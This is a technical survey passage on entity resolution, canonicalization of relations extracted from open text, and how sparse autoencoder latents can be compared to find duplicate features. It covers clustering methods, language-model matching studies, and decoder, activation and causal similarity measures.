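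The usual form of the model also assumes that fields are independent given match status, so among non-matching pairs, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely. This assumption fails for households, whose members often share both a surname and an address. With the values above, the model gives a probability of 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001, that two different people share both. If half of the pairs of different people who share an address also share a surname, the true probability is 0.0005, which is 50 times higher, so the model overstates the evidence for a match by 5.6 bits. Similarly, the latents "Capital L" and "lowercase l" are likely to have similar directions and labels without being duplicates, so adding the two scores as if they were independent would overstate the case for merging them.

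Binette and Steorts describe a study in which allowing for dependence between fields improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. They also report that actual error rates often differ from the rates users choose. For the 1990 US census, staff set thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. Later researchers proposed calibrating thresholds on a sample of labelled pairs, so some labels are needed even though EM does not require them.

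### When pairwise decisions contradict one another

Identity is transitive, so if record 1 describes the same person as records 2 and 3, then records 2 and 3 also describe the same person. The Fellegi-Sunter model judges each pair separately, so its decisions can be inconsistent. With a cutoff at even odds, it links record 1 to both record 2 and record 3, but rejects the link between records 2 and 3. A further step has to turn these contradictory decisions into groups, and which groups result depends on the method.

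| Method | Records end up in one group if | Result for the Doyle records |
|---|---|---|
| Connected components | a chain of links joins them | All three together |
| Single linkage | a chain of links joins them | All three together |
| Complete linkage | every pair among them passes the cutoff | 1 and 2 together, 3 apart |
| Correlation clustering | doing so gives the best total over all pairs | 1 and 2 together, 3 apart |
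| Latent-entity model | they are plausible copies of one entity's true values | All three together |

The simplest and standard repair is to take connected components, also called transitive closure, which accepts every link and ignores every rejection. This works for the Doyles, but a single false link can merge all the records of two different people. Suppose two people have four correctly linked records each, and one false link joins a record of the first to a record of the second. All eight records then form one group, even though the model rejected the other 15 pairs between the two people. Lauren and colleagues note that this risk grows with the size of the population.

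Hierarchical agglomerative clustering starts with each record in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until none are similar enough. Single linkage measures the similarity of two groups by their most similar pair of records, so stopping at a given cutoff produces the same groups as connected components. Complete linkage uses the least similar pair. After records 1 and 2 merge, their group's similarity to record 3 is the probability of 0.004 between records 2 and 3, so merging stops. Complete linkage would keep apart the two people with four records each, but it splits any entity whose records include one poorly matching pair. The records of people who move and change their names often include such a pair.

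Correlation clustering looks for the grouping that agrees with as many pair decisions as possible. A grouping agrees with a decision when it keeps a linked pair together or a rejected pair apart. For the eight records, one large group agrees with 13 of the 28 decisions and two groups agree with 27, so the method separates the two people. A weighted version adds up the weights of all pairs placed together. For the Doyles, grouping all three records scores 12.7 + 5.3 − 8.0 = 10.0, while leaving record 3 out scores higher, at 12.7. Finding the best grouping is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly for every large file, so software uses approximations.

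*Select Your Questions Wisely* (2017), a study of matching by crowd workers, uses correlation clustering to find the most likely grouping given uncertain answers. The result is the most likely grouping only if each pair is separate evidence, which isn't true in the Doyle example. The fields of records 2 and 3 slightly favour a match, at +2.0 bits. Their total is negative only because it includes the starting odds, which no longer apply to this pair once both records are linked to record 1, so the method treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a match.

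Other clustering methods have outperformed connected components on both real and simulated files. The survey *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (2019) reports that connected components had the worst accuracy of the methods it covers. Lauren and colleagues tested eleven algorithms, several from the study of social networks. One of these, Leiden, moves records between groups when doing so makes links denser inside groups and sparser between them. Compared with connected components, it cut linkage error by 66% on 50,000 simulated records of historical people and by 37% on 6.9 million South African laboratory records. Most of the gain came from keeping uncertain links inside otherwise dense groups, where a fixed cutoff would have dropped them.

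Leiden has a setting that controls how finely it divides the records. Lauren and colleagues tuned it on records whose true groups they knew, but nobody knows the true groups for latents. Label propagation, in which each record repeatedly adopts the most common group among its neighbours, needs no tuning and was nearly as accurate. But it was less stable than Leiden. Over five runs on the laboratory records, 95.3% of its groups stayed the same, compared with more than 99% for Leiden.

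### Latent entities and small clusters

Bayesian models avoid contradictory pair decisions by assigning records to entities instead of linking them to each other. (These entities are called "latent" because they are unobserved; they are unrelated to SAE latents.) *d-blink* (Marchant, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which each entity has a true value for every field. Each record belongs to one entity, and each of its fields either copies the true value or, with some probability, distorts it. An algorithm infers the assignments and true values from the records by repeatedly redrawing them in proportion to how well they explain the data. The share of draws in which two records belong to the same entity estimates the probability that they match.

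For the Doyles, such a model compares record 3 with an entity whose birth date is known from record 1. The evidence is roughly the +5.3 bits of the second pair, and the missing birth date in record 2 doesn't weaken it. The model also measures how uncertain the grouping is, and it needs no labelled pairs. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. d-blink was more than 300 times as efficient as its predecessor, and Binette and Steorts estimate that it can handle about a million records.

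Bayesian models also need an assumption about cluster sizes, and the standard one is wrong for records. In ordinary mixture models, each cluster takes a fixed share of the data, so a cluster with a 2% share has 20 records in a file of 1,000 and 20,000 in a file of a million. That makes sense for topics in a news archive, but one customer's records don't multiply in proportion to a shop's whole file. *Microclustering* (Miller, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015) formally defines the alternative. A model has the microclustering property when the size of the largest cluster, M, divided by the number of records, N, tends to zero as N grows.

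No mixture model with fixed parameters makes every cluster's share of the data shrink toward zero as the file grows. Miller and colleagues trace this to a theorem about models that satisfy two conditions: the order of the records does not matter, and the model for a small file agrees with what the model for a larger file implies about any part of it. Such a model either puts every record in its own cluster or has some chance of producing a cluster that keeps a fixed share of the data. Miller and colleagues gave up the second condition. Their model draws the number of clusters and then the size of each one, so the chance that a record starts a new cluster rises with the number of existing clusters. In the Dirichlet process, a common mixture model, the weight given to a new cluster stays constant while the existing clusters gain weight with every record. On 789 Italian survey records, none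 of the five models they compared reproduced the size of the largest cluster or the number of single records especially well, but the two designed for small clusters came closest. Betancourt and Zanella (2020) later developed a more general family of such models in *Random Partition Models for Microclustering Tasks*.

Latents probably don't always form small clusters. In the worst dictionary that Zhang and Wang surveyed, the 1.3 million redundant pairs amount to an average of more than 150 partners for each latent in the top quarter. Splitting is also a reason to expect more latents per concept in a wider dictionary. A method that assumes small clusters could break up these large groups.

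### Choosing a representative record

In entity resolution, "canonicalization" often means only the last step, in which each group gets one representative record. One approach selects an existing record, such as the most complete or the most similar to the rest. The other, data fusion, builds a new record field by field. Fusion can combine the best information from several records, but it can also produce a combination that was never true. Taking the most common value for each of the Doyle fields gives the surname "Doyle" and the address on Mill Road, both out of date. Taking the newest gives "Doyle-Marsh" and Quay Street, which is right for deliveries but makes an old invoice harder to recognize. Models such as d-blink infer the representative values together with the groups, so uncertainty about the groups carries over to the values, and vice versa.

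Some systems use merged records to find further matches. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Swoosh family of algorithms, which merge two matching records and compare the result with all the others. The merged record may then match a record that neither of its sources matched. This helps if the first merge was correct, but otherwise it spreads the error.

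For that reason, a careful system keeps provenance, meaning the original records, the group each belongs to, and the evidence and rule version behind each link. Suppose K. Doyle-Marsh turns out to be Katherine's twin sister, Karen. If the shop has kept its original records, it can delete the link between records 1 and 3 and form the groups again. One sister can keep the old identifier while the other gets a new one, and a log of the change lets staff correct orders filed under the wrong person. If the shop kept only the fused record, with one name, one address and one birth date, it can't recover the separate records. Some incremental methods, which add records to existing groups as they arrive, can also split or repair a group when new evidence contradicts it. Similarly, an inventory that replaces several latents with one averaged direction can't undo a mistaken merge unless it keeps the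 originals.

### What language models have changed

Language models can now judge many pairs of records without training data or hand-written rules. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tested them on records from sanctions lists, where the best reached F1 scores of 98–99%, compared with 91.3% for the rules in use. It concludes that further progress is more likely to come from blocking, clustering and human review than from better prompts. The advantage over rules depends on the data. On 2,194 pairs of product listings in *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a rule that counts shared words scored 0.950 and a language model 0.948. The model did better on pairs that shared few words but meant the same, such as abbreviated product names. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) found that larger models, and models that generate their answers as text, did not always match records more accurately.

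Language models can also compare more than two records at a time. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) has the model sort a set of records into groups. Other systems show the model a new record next to an existing group and ask whether the record belongs. Han and colleagues found that models using this second design accept more false matches when the group is larger. They took 266 French companies with known registration numbers and showed each model the same new record next to either one or sixteen verified records of a company. With sixteen, the rate at which models accepted records of similarly named but different companies rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points for six open-weight models, and by 22 and 24 points for two Claude models. The models became only slightly better at telling true members from false ones, so most of the change came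 from accepting records more readily, whether or not they belonged.

When a group of four already included one record from a different company, Qwen3-32B accepted another record from that company 65% of the time, compared with 33% when all four records were correct. The effect of group size did not appear for Czech and Bulgarian companies, where a single record with a full address was enough to identify the company. Short labels for latents are probably closer to the French case, since many different latents could share a label such as "legal language". Han and colleagues found a simple remedy for the French records, which was to use labelled examples to set a single acceptance threshold that gives the required precision. In a test on groups of easily confused companies, this raised recall by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1 for five of the models, with no detectable loss of precision.

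## How have relations extracted from open text been canonicalized?

Two customer records either describe the same person or they don't, because the person exists independently of the records. A relation phrase like "is mayor of" doesn't refer to a person or object, so whether it means the same as "runs the city of" depends on how finely one divides relations. Learned features raise the same difficulty, so relation phrases are a closer parallel to them than customer records are.

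### Why relation phrases are harder than names

One relation phrase often implies another without being its synonym. For example, being mayor of a city implies working in it, but not the reverse. The features "the word 'short'" and "starts with S" are related in the same way.

A phrase can also have several senses. "Belongs to" links a product to its maker in "The Wii belongs to Nintendo" and an island to its country in "Mallorca belongs to Spain". *Canonicalizing Open Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Heitz and colleagues, 2014) takes these examples from ReVerb, a large collection of extracted triples, and cites an estimate that about 22% of ReVerb's relation phrases are ambiguous. A latent that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles is ambiguous in the same way.

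Relations also have far more wordings than entities do. *COMBO* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark in which 3,200 distinct phrases express 79 relations, about 40 each, while 16,500 noun phrases refer to 13,800 entities, about 1.2 each. The assumption of small clusters, which suits customer records, would therefore be wrong for these relations. The relation clusters are large partly because the benchmark takes its relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and groups "was married to", "'s second wife" and "lover" under "spouse of". Someone who wanted to distinguish marriages from affairs would need different reference labels.

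### Comparing the arguments that phrases share

*Unsupervised Methods for Determining Object and Relation Synonyms on the Web* (Yates and Etzioni, 2009) describes RESOLVER, an early system tested on 2.1 million statements extracted from web pages. RESOLVER compares phrases by their spelling, which is enough to match "is capital of" with "is capital city of", and by their arguments, the pairs of names that appear as a phrase's subject and object.

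RESOLVER treats each phrase as an urn of possible argument pairs and the web text as a random sample from it. It counts two phrases as synonyms if every pair in the smaller urn is also in the other urn. Suppose two phrases have four possible pairs each, and the text contains two of them for each phrase. If every amount of overlap between the urns is equally likely beforehand, the probability that the phrases are synonyms is 6% when the samples share no pairs, 34% when they share one and 60% when they share two. Real phrases have many more possible pairs. Yates and Etzioni assumed 500 possible pairs for each one observed, a figure they tuned on a few labelled examples.

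An older measure compared two phrases' subjects and objects separately, ignoring which subject went with which object. It finds phrases that take the same types of argument, which need not be synonyms. Dash, Rossiello and colleagues (2020), in *Open Knowledge Graphs Canonicalization using Variational Autoencoders*, point out that "is born in" and "has died in" both link a person to a place. Comparing whole subject-object pairs can separate them, because many people die somewhere other than their birthplace. In RESOLVER's tests on relation phrases, comparing whole pairs gave 79% precision and 33% recall, against 61% and 28% for the older measure. The older measure's equivalent for latents is to check whether two latents fire in the same kinds of document, which is much weaker evidence that they are duplicates than firing on the same tokens.

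RESOLVER combines the two kinds of evidence as if they were independent, then repeatedly merges the best-matching groups. It compares only phrases that share an argument pair, and it ignores pairs shared by 50 or more groups. This blocking cut the number of comparisons from 51.5 million to about 106,000. The full system reached 90% precision and 35% recall on relation phrases, and 71% precision and 66% recall on names. Sparse data limits how well shared arguments can identify synonyms. In a separate ranking test, so many synonymous phrases had no extracted pair in common that the best possible score was 0.094 out of 1 for relations, compared with 0.57 for names.

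Many of RESOLVER's errors on names came from merging similar but distinct things, such as Larry Page with Sergey Brin, or Asia with Africa. Yates and Etzioni reduced these errors by counting how often the two names appeared on the web joined by "and", since people often write "Asia and Africa" but rarely join two names for the same thing. Blocking merges between names that were often joined this way raised precision on names from 71% to 78% and recall from 66% to 68%.

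### Rules that hold in both directions

RESOLVER compares arguments as raw strings, so it can't use the fact that "is headquartered in Mumbai" and "has headquarters in Bombay" refer to the same city. Galárraga and colleagues therefore first clustered the noun phrases or linked them to entries in Freebase, a knowledge base with fixed identifiers. They then ran AMIE, a program that searches for rules of the form "if x and y appear with one relation phrase, they also appear with another".

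The support of a rule is the number of argument pairs that appear with both phrases. Its confidence is the support divided by the number of pairs that could confirm or contradict the rule. Extracted data is incomplete, so a missing statement doesn't always count against a rule. When AMIE tests a rule that predicts birthplaces, it leaves out anyone whose birthplace isn't in the data. If the data gives a different birthplace from the one predicted, the prediction counts against the rule.

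Suppose a collection contains 200 person–city pairs for "was born in" and 120 for "birthplace is", with at most one city per person for each phrase. Both phrases appear for 100 people, and the city is the same for 90 of them. The collection also has 50 pairs for "is mayor of" and 2,000 for "works in". Forty of the mayors have at least one recorded workplace, and 38 of these mayors have one in the city they run. The 40 mayors account for 95 "works in" pairs because some have also worked elsewhere.

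| Rule | Support | Pairs that count | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "was born in" implies "birthplace is" | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| "birthplace is" implies "was born in" | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| "is mayor of" implies "works in" | 38 | 40 | 0.95 |
| "works in" implies "is mayor of" | 38 | 95 | 0.40 |

Galárraga and colleagues score an equivalence by the weaker of its two directions. The birthplace phrases score 0.90 and belong together. The other two score 0.40, even though one direction has the highest confidence in the table. A rule that is strong in only one direction is a sign of entailment, so the right response is to keep both entries and record "works in" as the more general relation. PATTY, an earlier system that Galárraga and colleagues describe, uses such one-way rules to build a hierarchy that places "daughter of" under "child of".

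AMIE's treatment of missing data is a drawback here. The other 1,905 "works in" pairs belong to people with no "is mayor of" statement, so they don't count against the reverse rule. If the collection listed only one workplace per mayor, that rule would have a confidence of 38/40, and the phrases would look like synonyms. Latents don't require an allowance for missing data, because researchers can run both latents on every token and see each case where only one fires, so they can divide by all the tokens on which the first latent fires.

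The direction of implication would then help distinguish duplicate latents from pairs in which one latent is more general than the other. When one latent fires almost only where another does, as in some of the pairs that Zhang and Wang examined, there is a one-way rule from the first to the second. Absorption can hide such a rule, however. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", the rule from the "short" latent to the "starts with S" latent will have a confidence near zero.

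Rules also need a minimum amount of support. Both "married" and "'s stepdaughter" connect the names Woody Allen and Soon-Yi Previn, but a rule based on that pair alone would wrongly link the two phrases. Galárraga and colleagues required at least five shared pairs. They then merged any equivalences that shared a phrase, which can make a group drift in meaning. One chain ran from "stand for" through "be an acronym for" and "be short for" to "refer to", which is much broader than "stand for".

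### Settling senses before merging

Ambiguous phrases make chains riskier because they can link unrelated phrases. "President Roosevelt" sometimes means "Franklin Roosevelt" and sometimes "Theodore Roosevelt", but those two names never refer to the same person. Yates and Etzioni explain that any grouping that puts each of the three names in exactly one group is therefore wrong.

Galárraga and colleagues reduced the ambiguity of relation phrases by attaching types (person, organization, location or string) to the arguments before looking for rules. This split "moved to" into several relations. For a person and a place it matched "move permanently to", and for two places it matched "located in". People then judged the resulting groups for pairwise precision, the share of merged pairs that belong together.

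| Source of noun phrases | Minimum confidence | Phrases grouped | Pairwise precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to Freebase | 0.8 | 522 | 0.946 |
| Linked to Freebase | 0.5 | 967 | 0.337 |
| Linked, with types | 0.8 | 752 | 0.997 |
| Linked, with types | 0.5 | 1,185 | 0.779 |
| Clustered automatically | 0.8 | 826 | 0.273 |

Types helped most at the lower threshold, where they more than doubled precision. The last row suggests that mistakes in grouping the noun phrases lead to mistakes in grouping the relations, although that test also used a different sample of triples. All the figures are somewhat inflated because the judges accepted a merge when one phrase was only slightly more general than the other. For example, they counted "be spoken in" and "be the official language of" as a correct pair, though many languages are spoken in countries where they have no official status.

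Another approach is to group occurrences instead of phrases, so that each use of "President Roosevelt" can be assigned to the right man. Yates and Etzioni tried this on about 4,000 mentions of people in newspaper articles, using nearby names as context, and reached 97% precision and 95% recall. The data was unusually clean, and they didn't test the method on relations. For an inventory of latents, it would mean splitting each latent's activations by context before comparing it with others. Otherwise, the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles could match one latent for philosophers and another for cities, and chaining those matches would put all three in one group.

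### Side information and learned vectors

*CESI* (Vashishth, Jain and Talukdar, 2018) compares learned vectors, whereas earlier methods compared strings and counts. It first collects side information, which is evidence of equivalence from outside the extracted triples or from other programs. For relation phrases, this evidence comes from a paraphrase database, the dictionary WordNet, AMIE's rules, and a program that assigns phrases to standard relations. Each source produces a list of pairs that probably mean the same thing.

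CESI then learns a vector for every noun phrase and relation phrase by minimizing a loss with three main parts, plus a penalty on long vectors:

L = λ₀ × (ranking loss) + Σₖ λₖ × (average of ‖rᵤ − rᵥ‖² over the pairs from source k) + (the same sum for noun phrases)

The ranking loss is low when extracted triples score higher than made-up ones. The second part pulls together the vectors rᵤ and rᵥ of two relation phrases that source k lists as equivalent. This is a penalty rather than a fixed rule, so the triples can outweigh a wrong suggestion. The weights λₖ are tuned on held-out data, so a misleading source can receive a low weight. CESI then clusters the vectors by complete linkage and represents each cluster by the phrase closest to its frequency-weighted average.

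On ReVerb45K, a dataset of 45,000 triples, CESI formed 2,116 groups of relation phrases and AMIE only 51. Five people judged 25 groups from each method, and pairwise precision was 72.6% for CESI and 66.2% for AMIE. Vashishth and colleagues couldn't measure recall because they had no answer key for relations. The comparison probably understates the precision AMIE can reach, because they ran it with a minimum support of 2 and a minimum confidence of 0.2, much looser than the settings Galárraga and colleagues had used.

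Later methods changed how the vectors and groups are learned. CUVA, by Dash and colleagues, uses variational autoencoders, networks that compress each phrase into a probability distribution. It represents each entity or relation as a bell-shaped distribution and learns these distributions together with the phrase vectors, so that each phrase has a probability of belonging to each group. *Multi-View Clustering for Open Knowledge Base Canonicalization* (Shen, Yang and Liu, 2022) clusters phrases twice, once using the triples and once using the source text. Each clustering provides the starting point for the next round of the other, and the final grouping gives more weight to the one with tighter, better separated groups. *Joint Open Knowledge Base Canonicalization and Linking* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) combines grouping phrases with linking them to an existing knowledge base, so that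 each task can improve the other.

These methods appeared to work better on names than on relations, partly because the earlier datasets had no reference labels for relations. The results in the rows below come from different datasets and measures, except that CESI and CUVA share a dataset for names.

| Method | Names | Relation phrases |
|---|---|---|
| RESOLVER (2009) | 78% precision, 68% recall | 90% precision, 35% recall |
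| Galárraga and colleagues (2014) | Pairwise F1 of 0.79 on ambiguous names | 94.6% pairwise precision, or 99.7% with types |
| CESI (2018) | Pairwise F1 of 0.82 | 72.6% pairwise precision |
| CUVA (2020) | Pairwise F1 of 0.86 | Not measured |
| Best relation method in COMBO (2023) | Average score of 0.86 for subjects, 0.89 for objects | Average score of 0.58 |

COMBO supplied the correct groupings that had been missing. Jiang and colleagues started from sentences with known Wikidata relations, extracted triples automatically and had people check them. Older methods did poorly on the relation phrases. CUVA scored 36.1 out of 100, about the same as clustering phrases by the average of random word vectors (36.0), and CESI scored 18.4. Methods based on BERT, a language model that gives the same phrase different vectors in different contexts, reached 54.5, or 58.5 after extra training on the triples.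 On names, even random vectors scored about 85, because most names for one entity share words.

The evidence on side information is mixed. On ReVerb45K noun phrases, CESI reached a pairwise F1 of 81.9, compared with 51.0 for similar vectors trained without side information, but ordinary word vectors alone reached 75.3. For COMBO's relation phrases, adding side information to ordinary word vectors cut the score from 35.6 to 17.9. This may be because lists of equivalent phrases ignore context, treating "was born in" as having one meaning whether a city or a year follows it.

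Side information helps when it is reliable and adds information that the main evidence lacks. For latents, decoder directions and firing patterns could serve as two views, much like the triples and the source text. A label written from the examples that activate a latent most strongly adds little independent evidence, because it largely repeats the firing patterns.

### SAE latents as a shared vocabulary

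In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents as evidence for matching items across separately built systems, such as classes in two knowledge bases, columns in two tables, or the same theorem in two formal languages. Few of the items are relations, but the study's collections of conference terms include some, such as "has first name".

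Their method, SAE-IDF, runs a language model on each item in context, for example a class name after a list of its members. An SAE converts the activations at the item's own tokens into latent activations, and the method averages these across the tokens. It then multiplies each latent's average by a rarity weight, log(N/(1 + n)), where N is the number of items and n is the number on which the latent fires. It sets negative weights to zero. With 1,000 items and natural logarithms, a latent that fires on nine items gets a weight of 4.6, one that fires on 499 gets 0.7, and one that fires on all of them gets 0. Galárraga and colleagues had used similar weights for words in names, so that "Rhine River" and "Ruhr River" would not match just because both contain "River". Finally, the method ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between their vectors of weighted latent activations.

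Yang and colleagues tested whether the learned latents mattered by replacing the SAE with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity while keeping the weighting. They also tried the real SAE without weights. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks for Gemma-2-9B, where a correct answer counts as 1 in first place, ½ in second place, and so on.

| Task | Original activations | Random dictionary, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
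|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes, NELL to DBpedia | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |
| Classes, YAGO to Wikidata | 0.860 | 0.797 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
| Conference terms, Arabic to English | 0.595 | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.722 |
| Theorems, Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |

Rarity weighting alone doesn't explain the gain, because the random dictionary did worse than the original activations on every task in the study. The learned latents weren't enough by themselves either. Without weights, latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary tokens supplied 56–91% of the similarity between correctly matched items. One of them, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", fires on 99% of tokens. Similarity scores between latents could have the same problem if common contexts count as much as rare ones.

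Simpler or specially trained alternatives sometimes did as well as SAE-IDF. Removing the most common direction from the original activations gave 0.760 on Chinese conference terms, compared with 0.754 for SAE-IDF. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained for search, beat SAE-IDF in 8 of 15 comparisons, including all those on formal mathematics.

In one of the failures, SAE-IDF ranked the English "has name" above "has first name" for a Chinese term meaning "has first name". Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't capture that having a first name entails having a name but not the reverse.

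The effect of dictionary size also varied by task. On theorems in the language HOL Light, scores rose from 0.817 with 16,000 latents to 0.935 with a million. On conference terms, they peaked at 0.774 with 65,000 latents and fell to 0.730 with a million. Splitting could cause such a fall, because two terms for the same thing may activate different narrow latents in a large dictionary but the same latent in a smaller one. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. One way to test it would be to group the latents before matching.

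## What evidence shows that two latents are the same feature?

Researchers can compare two latents by the direction each one writes, the tokens on which it fires, its effect on the model's output, and its label. Suvorikova and colleagues give formulas for the first three but leave labels out of their study. All three formulas are cosines, so a perfect match scores 1.

### Decoder direction

Decoder directions have length 1, so their similarity is a dot product:

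decoder similarity = dᵢ · dⱼ

Computing decoder similarity requires no text or runs of the language model, which makes it practical for surveys of whole dictionaries. Zhang and Wang considered comparing encoders (the directions that latents read) but rejected the idea, arguing that two latents can have similar encoders because they face the same sparsity constraints, without sharing a meaning. They conclude that decoder similarity measures redundancy in meaning directly. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, in which similarity of direction and similarity of explanation had a rank correlation of only 0.42.

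Whether latents are compared by encoder or decoder often makes little difference. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained an SAE on text from a single domain, then matched each Gemma Scope latent to the nearest latent in that SAE, once by decoder and once by encoder. Most latents with a close decoder match also had a close encoder match, but a smaller group matched one latent by decoder and a different one by encoder.

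Agreement about which latent is nearest is weak evidence that two latents are the same, because the nearest latent may still be far away. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that matching two dictionaries by encoder and by decoder can produce largely the same pairs even when few of those pairs are closely aligned.

### Activation pattern

Activation similarity compares how strongly two latents fire on the same tokens:

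activation similarity = E[fᵢfⱼ] / √(E[fᵢ²] × E[fⱼ²])

E is the average over all tokens in a body of text. Activations are never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1. If latents always fired at the same strength, the score would equal the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the square root of the product of the number on which each fires. Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and "whose" fired 316 and 57 times, including 7 times together. Under this simplification, they would score 7/√(316 × 57), or about 0.05, even though they write nearly the same direction.

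The formula does not correct for chance overlap. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens would score 0.5, while two that each fire on 1% would score 0.01. A score of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence that two rare latents are the same feature, but it is no evidence when both fire on half of all tokens.

The activation similarity of two latents also depends on the text used to measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) studied words with several senses, such as "bank". In SAEs for two small language models, 18–36% of the latents active on such words responded about equally to both senses, which suggests that they track the word rather than its meaning. Suppose one latent fires on every use of "bank", and another fires at the same strength but only on the financial sense. In business news where 95% of the uses are financial, their activation similarity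 is √0.95, or 0.97. In a river guide where only 10% of the uses are financial, it is 0.32.

High decoder similarity implies nothing about activation similarity, and vice versa. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two examples. In the first, every activation vector lies along one direction g and varies only in its length z. One latent fires at strength z when z is at most 2, another fires at strength z when z is above 2, and both have decoder direction g. Together they reconstruct every vector exactly, with a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. In the second, every activation vector is z(g₁ + g₂), with g₁ and g₂ at right angles. Two latents both fire at strength z, but one has decoder direction g₁ and the other has g₂. The reconstruction is again exact, but decoder similarity is 0 and activation similarity is 1.

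These constructions are possible, but they don't show what training tends to produce. An encoder that only replaces negative values with zero could not compute a latent that stops firing once z passes 2, although real latents can use other directions to tell contexts apart. The sparsity penalty also discourages pairs of latents that always fire together but write to different directions.

Real dictionaries contain latents that have similar decoder directions but fire most strongly on different tokens. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) compared Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of the same model that differed in width or sparsity. It paired latents that were each other's nearest neighbours by decoder direction and checked whether both fired most strongly on the same token in the test text. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.70, only 42.7% did in one comparison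 and 38.8% in another, although the median cosines were 0.90 and 0.87. Agreement rose with similarity, from 11.2% and 10.5% for cosines between 0.50 and 0.60 to 60.2% and 52.3% for those above 0.90.

The low agreement probably exaggerates how much the activation patterns differ. Latents in the released dictionaries typically fired at around 100 positions in the test text, so two latents with almost the same pattern could still rank their strongest positions differently. In SAEs that Noël trained on the same model, agreement fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the test text grew sixteenfold, since more text contains more positions that could rank first. Activation similarity uses every token, so it should be less sensitive to near-ties among the strongest positions. The disagreement matters more for labels, because models usually write them from only the strongest examples.

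### Effect on the model's output

Causal similarity compares how the output changes when a researcher removes each latent's contribution. Let F be the part of the model that turns an activation vector x into an output, such as a score for every possible next token. Removing latent i changes the output by

eᵢ = F(x − fᵢdᵢ) − F(x)

and the similarity of two latents is

causal similarity = E[eᵢ · eⱼ] / √(E[‖eᵢ‖²] × E[‖eⱼ‖²])

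A score of −1 means that the two removals have opposite effects.

Suvorikova and colleagues show how this measure relates to the other two when F is linear. In that case a fixed matrix J converts any change in the activation vector into a change in the output, so eᵢ = −fᵢJdᵢ. The product eᵢ · eⱼ is then fᵢfⱼ × (Jdᵢ · Jdⱼ). Only fᵢfⱼ varies from token to token, so the formula splits into two factors:

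causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jdᵢ, Jdⱼ)

A cosine is never greater than 1, so causal similarity cannot exceed activation similarity. The second factor resembles decoder similarity, but it compares the directions after the rest of the model has acted on them, which may completely change the angle between them. Suppose two directions share a large component that has no effect on the output, and each also has a component a tenth as long that does. If the small components point in opposite directions, the decoder similarity is 0.98, but the causal similarity is −1 when the latents always fire together in the same proportion. J can also map two directions at right angles to the same change in output.

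Language models are not linear, so the factorization is only an approximation, and it works best for small contributions. For example, the curve F(z) = z + Kz³ has a slope of 1 at z = 0 for any K. Removing a contribution of 1 from there moves z to −1. A linear approximation predicts that the output changes by −1, but it actually changes by −1 − K.

The effects of two latents should be compared at the same tokens, because the effect of removing a latent can depend more on the token than on the latent. Many studies save computation by removing a latent only at the token where it fires most strongly. In Noël's experiment with six SAEs trained from the same random start, differences between token positions for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance in measured effects. When Noël measured each SAE at its own strongest tokens, 7.6% of the variance in one language model and 11.9% in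 another appeared to come from differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents. At shared tokens, these shares fell to 0.0% and 2.4%, though another way of choosing the shared tokens left 6.3% in the second model.

The effect of removing a latent also depends on the size of the contribution removed. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's latents with latents from an untrained dictionary that fired about as often. Removing the trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of removing the untrained ones, but after Noël divided each effect by the size of the contribution removed, the ratio was 1.69. Causal similarity avoids this dependence on size by dividing by the overall size of each latent's effects.

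### Parents and siblings

All three numerical measures have trouble with splitting. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for a feature, the parent, and a larger dictionary divides its activations among several children that write the same direction. Let m be the parent's average squared activation and mᵢ the part of it that falls to child i. Wherever the child fires, it fires as strongly as the parent, so E[fᵢf] is simply mᵢ. Dividing by √(mᵢ × m) gives

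similarity of child i to parent = √(mᵢ/m)

If a parent latent splits into two equal children, each child has an activation similarity of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the parent. The children never fire on the same token, so their activation similarity to each other is 0. Their causal similarity is also exactly 0, even in a nonlinear model, because on any token at least one of them has no contribution to remove.

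The table gives the scores for this split and for absorption. The absorption rows use the earlier example, in which 25% of tokens start with "s" and a fifth of those are the word "short". They compare the latents before and after the "short" latent takes over the general feature.

| Pair of latents | Decoder | Activation | Causal, if F is linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and one of two equal children | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
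| Two children of one parent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Starts with S", before and after absorption | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| "short", before and after absorption | 0.71 | 1 | Depends on F |

The last row shows the risk of relying on activation patterns alone. Both versions of the "short" latent fire on exactly the same tokens, but the later one also adds the "starts with S" direction to its output.

A search for shared tokens will miss sibling latents, because they divide the occurrences of one feature between them. They are like "a" and "an", which do the same job but never appear in the same place. RESOLVER could find synonymous relation phrases by looking for shared arguments, because different writers state the same fact in different words. "Was born in" and "birthplace is", for example, appear with many of the same people and cities.

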